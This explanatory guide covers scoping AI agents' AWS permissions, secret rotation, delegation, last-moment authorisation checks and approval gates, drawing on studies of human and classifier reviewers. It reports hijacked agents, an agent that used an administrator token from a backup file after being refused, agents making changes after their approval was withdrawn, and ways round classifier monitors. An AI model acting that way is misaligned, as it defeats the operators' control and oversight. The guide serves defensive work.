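The middle statement lets the agent store a new password without letting it read existing ones. Writing and reading are separate permissions, and according to AWS's *PutSecretValue*, the reply to a write request contains the secret's name and version but not its value.

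The Deny statement stops the agent from taking any IAM action, assuming another role, reading any secret or changing who may read one. The asterisk before `GetSecretValue` extends the ban to the command that fetches several secrets at once. The Deny statement still applies if a secret's own policy allows the agent to read it or somebody later attaches a broader policy. The company should repeat the statement in the boundary, in case an engineer removes it from the role while tidying up. The agent can't edit either copy, because both deny it every IAM action.

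This version has two practical problems. Storing a new password in Secrets Manager doesn't change the password in the database, so the service will fail to log in unless something else updates the database. The agent also has the new password, because it supplied it.

Secrets Manager's rotation feature can solve both problems. The agent only requests a rotation, and a separate rotation function with its own role creates the password, sets it in the database and stores it. According to AWS's *RotateSecret*, the reply to the agent contains only identifiers. The company would replace the agent's `PutSecretValue` permission with permission to rotate this one secret and run its rotation function.

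A request to rotate a secret can also name a different rotation function or change the schedule. An agent that chooses a function whose code it controls might capture the new password. AWS provides conditions on both settings, so the policy can refuse any request to change them.

### What a hijacked agent could still do

Suppose the company adopts the rotation version, and planted text then takes over the agent completely. With its own credentials, the agent can't read the payroll password, update another service or create an administrator. It can still do the following:

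- **Run its own code as the service.** Whatever it deploys has all the permissions of the function's role. The service needs the database password, so its role can presumably read it, and the new code can read it too.
- **Break the service** by deploying code that doesn't work.
- **Start a rotation at a bad moment.** Programs that fetch the password during a rotation may briefly get the old one.
- **Leak what it has already seen**, such as logs or source code, if it can send data out.

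An agent running its own code is by far the most serious risk. The intruder in the Sysdig case became an administrator this way, because the function that ran the code had an administrator role. In the example, the explicit deny on reading secrets protects every password except the one the service itself uses.

The company therefore has to restrict the service as well as the agent. The function's role should be able to read only `sales-db`, and the database account behind that password should have access only to the sales tables, preferably read-only. AWS can also require new code to have a trusted signature. If the build system signs code only after it passes the system's checks, and the agent can't sign code, a hijacked agent can't deploy arbitrary code.

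### Passing authority to another agent

Agents often hand part of a job to other agents. If the deployment agent asks a second agent to rotate the password and passes on its own credential, the second agent can also deploy code. A safer system lets each handover narrow the authority but never widen it. If Aₙ is the set of actions that agent n may take, and Q is the set it asks to hand over, the next agent receives

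Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ ∩ Q

The deployment agent holds {deploy, rotate} and passes {rotate} to a second agent. If planted text makes the second agent request {deploy} for a third, the third receives nothing, because {rotate} and {deploy} have no action in common.

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, checked whether common tools for building agents enforce such limits. They ran LangGraph with a script in place of the model, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read the authorisation specification of the Model Context Protocol. By default, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen placed no limits on what an agent could do. LangGraph, for example, ran tool calls outside the agent's task. None of the three is presented as an authorisation system, so developers are supposed to add these controls themselves.

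The protocol does better because its tokens work only for the server they were issued for. But it doesn't require an agent to pass on less authority than it has when it delegates to another agent. Many operators don't even use the protection the protocol has. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a survey of 7,973 live servers in which Zhou and colleagues found that more than 40% offered tools with no authentication.

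Researchers also built a broker that issues a new token each time one agent hands a task to another. The token covers only the delegated task, expires soon and works only for the agent that receives it. In 2,000 simulated handovers, a compromised agent could take an average of 1.5 actions with this token, compared with all 8,100 when agents shared one broad token. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds, which is negligible next to the time a model takes to answer.

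The gap between 1.5 and 8,100 is largely a result of the setup, in which the shared token opened everything. The finding that an agent's reach depended on its task, not on the size of the company, is more useful. Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a related product, and they haven't yet tested the broker with a live model or built it into any of the frameworks. In their tests, a stolen token also worked if the thief could pose as the agent it belonged to.

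Even with narrow tokens, a hijacked second agent could put instructions in its report to the deployment agent. The deployment agent still has the right to deploy, so it should treat the report with as much suspicion as it would a web page.

### Checking permission at the last moment

A temporary credential can stay valid after the approval behind it is withdrawn. Suppose the owner of the sales service approves version 41 at 10:00 and the agent starts its tests. At 10:10 the owner withdraws the approval. The agent's credential is valid until 10:30, so AWS would still accept the deployment at 10:20.

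Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, proposes what he calls commit-time authorisation. The service that makes the change must confirm, in the same indivisible step, that a complete justification for it still exists:

- An approval is still in force.
- The facts it relied on, such as the current version, haven't changed.
- Any steps that had to come first are finished.
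- The change is exactly the one that the approval covers.
- Nobody has cancelled the run of work it belongs to.

All five parts must belong to the same justification. Suppose the approval for version 41 is still in force, but the owner has withdrawn the approval for version 42, which is now the current version. A system that checks separately for an approval in force and an approval that matches the current version will find both, even though no approval in force covers version 42. The correct test is whether one justification J has every part p valid (∃J ∀p), not whether each part is valid in some justification (∀p ∃J).

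Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories about mistakes of this kind in Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. The flaws have all since been fixed. In 12 cases the product did something that the approval didn't cover. In the other five the approval remained valid after a relevant change, such as a change to the script that a person had approved.

He then tested whether agents notice such changes themselves. Five models worked through 18 tasks under instructions to make a change only while its approval and conditions still held. During the task, the owner withdrew the approval or altered something it depended on. The table counts the runs in which an agent completed the task with a change it no longer had permission to make:

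| Model | No signal | Received a notice | Could check the status |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

Fable's totals are smaller because Anthropic's interface refused some requests on security grounds. The three strongest models almost always respected a notice. A status tool helped much less because most models seldom used it. GPT-5.6 Sol checked after the change in 34 of 36 runs, but Sonnet did so in only 12. A model that finished the task couldn't avoid some of the failures in the "no signal" column, because its tools couldn't show that the approval was gone.

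When the service made the check itself, no unauthorised change went through. This follows from the experiment's design, which judged each change by the same rule the service enforced. On an ordinary path, the check added only 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds compared with a simpler authorisation check.

A company can't add such a check inside AWS's own services, but it could put one in its own deployment service and give only that service the right to update `sales-report`. If a different system stores the approvals, that system can issue a short-lived, single-use reservation, though the reservation may remain valid briefly after the owner withdraws the approval.

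### Hiding a tool until the agent may use it

An agent can also work with a shorter list of tools. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Suresh Babu, 2026) describes hiding each risky tool until the task needs it and a trusted step has recorded the necessary authorisation. In the example, the deployment tool would appear only after the build system had recorded that version 41 passed its tests.

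The test used 80 simulated tasks in which a dangerous tool looked useful too early, with three versions of a planted instruction for each. When a comparison method showed the agent only the tools needed for its next step, but ignored risk, all seven models called the dangerous tool in 25% of trials. None called it when risky tools were hidden until authorised, but the models used about 17% more tokens (the units of text they process) because they sometimes took an extra step to obtain authorisation.

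The result shows, as expected, that an agent can't call a tool it doesn't have, but it doesn't show how well the models resist planted text. All seven models had exactly the same failure rate, probably because the experiment forced them to choose a tool at each step where possible, and sometimes gave them little choice.

A more surprising result came from the setting that controls how strongly the method favors safer routes to the goal. When Iyer and Suresh Babu set it too low, half of the tasks that legitimately needed a risky tool failed. The method kept choosing a short route through a tool that the agent wasn't yet allowed to use, and then blocked it, so the agent became less useful but no less safe.

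The protection fails if text from outsiders can set the authorisation record, and it doesn't limit how an agent uses a tool once it has access. It also does little to restrict an agent with a general command line, which may be able to make the same request without the hidden tool. The role's permissions still matter most for such an agent.

### When a tight policy gets in the way

All of these limits block some legitimate work. The deployment agent may need to read a setting that nobody thought of, or to restore an old version at night. Each failure takes up somebody's time, and the quickest fix is to give the agent a broader role. According to Microsoft, the fastest way to create long-term risk is to grant an owner or administrator role to unblock a pilot and never reduce it afterwards.

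AWS has a tool that writes a policy from the logs of what an identity has done. This works well for routine jobs, but the logs won't include a rare task such as recovering from a failed release. They may also include things the agent should never have done, and a policy based on them would permit those again. An engineer has to read the policy before using it.

A company can collect those logs more safely in a separate test account with invented data. It can give the agent a broad role there, see what each job requires, and write the production policy from that. Mistakes in the test account do little harm, provided it holds no production credentials.

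When an agent unexpectedly needs a permission it lacks, granting it temporarily is better than adding it to the role permanently. Suppose this happens eight times a month, with a different permission each time. Adding each one permanently would leave the role with 96 extra permissions after a year, whereas if each grant expired after an hour, the role would rarely have more than one. Removing unused permissions every quarter, as AWS recommends, would help, but 24 permanent ones could still build up between reviews.

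### Stronger credentials within reach

An agent that is refused access can also look for another credential, as happened in the cases from Anthropic's internal log. If the deployment agent runs on an engineer's laptop and can read the engineer's administrator key, it can reach the whole account, however narrow its own role is. Narrowing the role may even increase the danger in that case, because the agent is refused more often and has more reasons to search.

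What an agent does after a refusal seems to depend partly on whether it has a permitted alternative. In another of Santos-Grueiro's experiments, agents fixed a bug and then had to publish the result. In 12 runs with the three strongest models, the owner withdrew permission to publish to production without telling the agent. The service refused, and in 11 of the runs the agent published to a staging area instead, for which it had separate permission. In the other run it published nothing. The instructions had named staging as a fallback, and 12 runs is a small sample, but telling an agent what to do after a refusal takes little effort. The deployment agent could be told to stop, report the missing permission and ask for a temporary grant.

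The company can't rely on that instruction alone, so it also has to keep stronger credentials away from the agent. It could cap the engineer's own role, but AWS points out that this also restricts the engineer's work. It is usually better to run the agent in a container that holds only the temporary credentials for its task and can't reach the host machine's files or metadata service. The company should do this before it spends much time refining the agent's policy, because until then the agent can do anything allowed by the strongest credential it can find.

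## Who approves secret access and policy changes

Even a carefully scoped agent's role will sometimes leave out a secret or permission that the agent needs. When the agent requests it, a company can apply a fixed rule that always refuses, have a person decide each request, or have a second AI model judge them.

| Gate | What it sees | How it typically fails | What it costs |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
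| Fixed rule | The identity, the action and the resource | Blocks legitimate work, or misses an action that nobody wrote a rule for | Almost nothing per request |
| Person | What the prompt shows, plus what they already know | Approves out of habit, or can't tell what a command will do | Attention, and delay while the agent waits |
| Second model | Usually the user's messages and the agent's commands | Treats a vague request as permission | A few seconds and a little money |

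### What a fixed rule can refuse

The explicit deny in the deployment agent's policy applies the same way every time, and no text in a web page can change it.

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a test of four coding agents, describes one agent that tried to clear a lock with a destructive administrative operation. A gate outside the model blocked the operation seven times. The agent reported that it had tried several credentials, including an administrator token from a backup file, but the gate blocked the operation whichever credential it used.

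How reliably a rule works depends on where the company puts it. According to Anthropic, the Claude Code program enforces permission rules, not the model. Some of these rules match the text of a command. Anthropic says a rule that requires approval for `git push`, which uploads code, misses the same command written with an extra option. An AWS policy doesn't have this weakness, because AWS checks the action it receives, however the agent worded the command.

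Users can also state a limit in conversation, such as "don't push", and auto mode's classifier will block actions that break it. But the limit can disappear when the program shortens a long conversation, so Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any limit that must hold.

Many sensible limits can't be written as fixed rules. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined the security rules that developers write in Claude Code's instruction files. It estimated that built-in controls could enforce about 17% of them, and a check by human annotators suggested that the true share was lower. For example, no permission pattern can enforce "never commit secrets", because whether a commit breaks that rule depends on what the files contain.

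A blanket ban works best for actions an agent never needs to take, such as editing its own policy or reading a whole secret store. If the agent sometimes has a good reason to take an action, a person or a system has to judge the request.

### Why people approve almost everything

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. That figure alone doesn't prove they are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts if only one in a thousand were dangerous.

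The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work. They may often do so because they prefer a different approach, not because the plan is dangerous. Still, the gap suggests that people push back when they have something readable to judge.

Most permission prompts are not very readable. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that the typical prompt in current products shows a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 incident reports and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases the user had let actions run without a prompt, and in 31 the prompt didn't make the effect clear, with some cases involving both.

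Security researchers use the term "approval fatigue" for the habit of approving requests without reading them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which includes interviews with software practitioners, adds that repeated approvals may reflect pressure to deliver work rather than growing trust in the agent. Many users eventually turn the approval prompts off. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips them.

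### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic's study, published in August 2026, compared people directly with auto mode. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding task. The testers knew somebody was evaluating them, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved it.

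Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers refused only 6 that auto mode allowed. The other figures follow by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
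| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the tester or auto mode could have vetoed a command, together they would have stopped 943 commands (137 + 800 + 6), or 89.6%. That is only 0.6 percentage points more than auto mode would have stopped alone.

The testers were also worse than usual at catching what the model missed. They refused 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, or about 5%. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the model's, they would have refused about 16. A person clicking through the same prompts is therefore a poor backup for the model.

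These results call for caution, partly because Anthropic was testing its own product and published them in the announcement that made auto mode the default. The testers weren't working on their own systems, so they had little to lose and less knowledge to draw on. The study also doesn't report how many safe commands each side would have refused. Willison accepts that approval fatigue is real, but he notes that 11% of the dangerous commands still got past auto mode and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims.

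For secrets and policy changes, the main problem is that the dangerous command arrived among many routine prompts. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An engineer who gets three well-described requests a week is in a very different position, which the study doesn't measure. But even the early rate of 17% was low, so asking people less often probably won't be enough unless the requests also become easier to understand.

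Anthropic's data from real use supports the same conclusion. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested. This evidence is weaker because users weren't randomly assigned to a mode and may have been doing different kinds of work.

### What a model reviewer misses

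Auto mode's error rate depends heavily on the test. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li et al., 2026) tested it on infrastructure tasks where the user's goal was clear but the exact target or level of risk was not. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, worked with Anthropic on synthetic attacks designed to find weak points in auto mode's classifier.

| Test | Dangerous actions missed |
| :- | -: |
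| Anthropic, March 2026: 52 real overeager actions | 17% |
| Anthropic, March 2026: 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Ji and colleagues, April 2026: all actions in ambiguous tasks | 81.0% |
| Ji and colleagues, April 2026: only actions the classifier reviewed | 70.3% |
| Anthropic and Apollo Research: synthetic attacks, after improvements | 7% |
| Anthropic's tester study | 11% |

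The 17% comes from about nine missed actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. Ji and colleagues say their much higher figures reflect a different workload and don't contradict Anthropic's. Their tests also predate several changes to auto mode. The classifier wrongly blocked 31.9% of the safe actions it reviewed in those tests, compared with 0.4% on Anthropic's ordinary internal traffic.

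The ambiguous tasks were probably hard for the same reason that the classifier missed some of the 52 real actions. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had detected that the action was dangerous but was wrong about whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

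This weakness matters a lot for secrets and access policies, because reading a production password can be right or wrong depending on who authorised it. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen et al., 2026) tested eight review systems on this by keeping each operation the same and changing only the evidence of permission. Two systems judged all 160 cases correctly, while another allowed 58 of the 80 forbidden operations.

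The study also included 1,215 requests governed by formal access policies. The best model wrongly approved one request and refused ten legitimate ones. Adding a second model with a veto prevented the wrong approval but blocked another 171 legitimate requests. The correct answers in this test came from ordinary policy software, so a company whose rules are already written as formal policies should let that software decide.

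A system can block a request without the model having made a sound judgement. In one format, a small model gave no usable answer in at least 117 of 160 cases. Each failure blocked the operation and would have looked like a correct refusal to anyone counting only blocked operations.

The same question can also get different answers. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured how much unnecessary access five defences, including auto mode, left open. The scores changed depending on which model made the decisions, and they also changed when the same questions were repeated.

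In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, the security researcher wunderwuzzi (2026) reported getting past auto mode in August 2026. Anthropic does not present auto mode as a security boundary and says it "does not guarantee safety". For high-stakes changes to production systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves.

A company could make a model reviewer stricter for secret reads and policy changes than for ordinary work. Auto mode originally used a fast filter followed by a more careful second stage. The filter alone missed 6.6% of the real overeager actions but blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones, which would be intolerable if it applied to every command. With ten secret reads or policy changes a week, a similar rate would cause less than one false alarm a week on average.

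### A request that a person can judge

In the earlier example, the deployment agent needed temporary permission to give the sales service more memory. Suppose it asks for this in order to deploy version 42, and a separate approval service would grant it. A poor prompt might show the engineer only the command that this service would run:

```
aws iam put-role-policy --role-name deploy-agent
  --policy-name temp --policy-document file://change.json
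```

The permissions are in `change.json`, so the engineer can't tell from the prompt whether the command would give the agent control of one function or of the whole account.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this kind of missing information affects a model reviewer. In the tests, an ordinary-looking command ran a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote a file. With auto mode's own classifier, harm occurred in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks. With the same agent and reviewing model, harm fell to 6.9% when the reviewer was first shown what the command did in an isolated copy of the project.

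Showing the reviewer a command's effects also reduced false alarms. In another comparison, a reviewer that saw the full conversation but not the effects blocked 61.8% of harmless versions of the same tasks. When it saw the effects, it blocked 1.0%, and the median review time stayed about the same, at 3.2 seconds.

Wu and colleagues can undo a rejected command because it runs in a sealed container. A company can't safely try out a real policy change in this way, since it takes effect as soon as AWS accepts it. But software can compare the permissions before and after the proposed change, including the indirect ones that a graph of the account would reveal. A sound request would then look more like this:

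| Field | Content |
| :- | :- |
| Action | Allow `lambda:UpdateFunctionConfiguration` |
| Target | The deployment agent's role, for the function `sales-report` only |
| Duration | 15 minutes, then automatic removal |
| Resulting permissions | The agent can change the function's memory, time limit, environment variables and other settings. It still can't change the function's role or any other function |
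| Can it be undone? | The permission, yes. Changed settings need restoring separately |
| Agent's reason (unverified) | Version 42 runs out of memory |

The line on resulting permissions shows the engineer that the grant covers more than memory. The engineer might then change the memory setting themselves and grant the agent no access. For a request to read a secret, the same line should list what the secret gives access to.

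AWS recommends that the request include the agent's reasoning, an impact assessment and the history of the task. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations from its classifier's input so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision. A persuasive explanation can mislead a person too, so it is safer to have ordinary software fill in every other field and to put the agent's reason last, with a warning that nobody has checked it.

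The owner of the secret or the affected system should usually make the decision, rather than the developer who is waiting for the agent to finish, because that developer has an obvious reason to say yes.

### Running exactly what the person approved

If somebody edits `change.json` after the engineer approves the request, the same command could grant different permissions. The approval therefore has to cover the file's contents as well as its name. As in the Secret-Use Delegation Protocol, the approval service can check a fingerprint of the exact policy just before making the change.

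Several systems already work this way. *KedgeFlow* (2026), a design for controlling company agents, tests whether an approval still works after the resource or parameters change, and whether it can be used twice. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026), about agents that develop trading strategies, includes a test in which a file is edited after review without affecting how it behaves. The old approval still shouldn't cover the edited file, because deciding which changes are harmless would require another review.

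The approval also has to happen somewhere the agent can't reach. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) found that planted text could lead browser agents to approve access screens themselves. In one pattern AWS describes, the reviewer signs in to a separate application that holds the credentials needed to continue. The application should also record who approved what and when.

### Why standing approvals don't fit

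Standing approvals are useful for routine work, but they move the decision to when somebody grants the approval. AWS advises limiting each one to a specific command, set of parameters or resource, and never approving every future operation of a given type. It says higher-risk operations should either be ineligible for standing approval or need regular reconfirmation.

It is better to make production secrets and policy changes ineligible for standing approval. What a secret gives access to can change after the approval is granted. Policy changes rarely repeat exactly, so a standing approval broad enough to be useful would have to cover changes that nobody had seen.

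In auto mode, a user's approval normally covers only the action it names, but the user can choose to make it a standing approval. A company that wants to prohibit standing approvals for a whole class of actions needs its own rule.

If a job needs the same password every night, approvals would soon become a formality. With a broker or a rotation function, the agent doesn't need to read the password.

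### Saving human attention for a few requests

Suppose the company's agents take 2,000 actions a day. A person who spent ten seconds reviewing each would need more than five and a half hours. If only six requests a day reached that person, they could spend five minutes on each and finish in half an hour.

The company can get from 2,000 to six by applying the gates in order. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which deny rules apply first, then rules that allow low-risk actions, and a person decides the rest. A model can decide most of those remaining actions, as in auto mode, while secret reads and policy changes still go to a person.

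Fixed rules should decide which requests go to a person. AWS warns against leaving this decision to a language model exposed to the same untrusted material as the request, because planted text could cause it to mark a dangerous request as low-risk. A model can still review the few requests in the top tier and warn the engineer, but it shouldn't be able to approve one alone.

The most important limits should hold even when an approver makes a mistake. If the agent's role and its permissions boundary both deny changes to IAM policies, AWS will refuse the agent's attempt to make itself an administrator, even if an engineer and a classifier both approve it by mistake. The approval service needs its own cap because it can grant permissions and would otherwise be the easiest way around the agent's limits.

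Some requests will arrive when nobody is available. AWS recommends a time limit, after which the request goes to a second reviewer or fails safely, usually by blocking the operation. An agent that asks for more memory at three in the morning may have to wait until someone starts work. The company can keep an engineer on call for services that can't wait, but a delay of a few hours does little harm for most policy changes.
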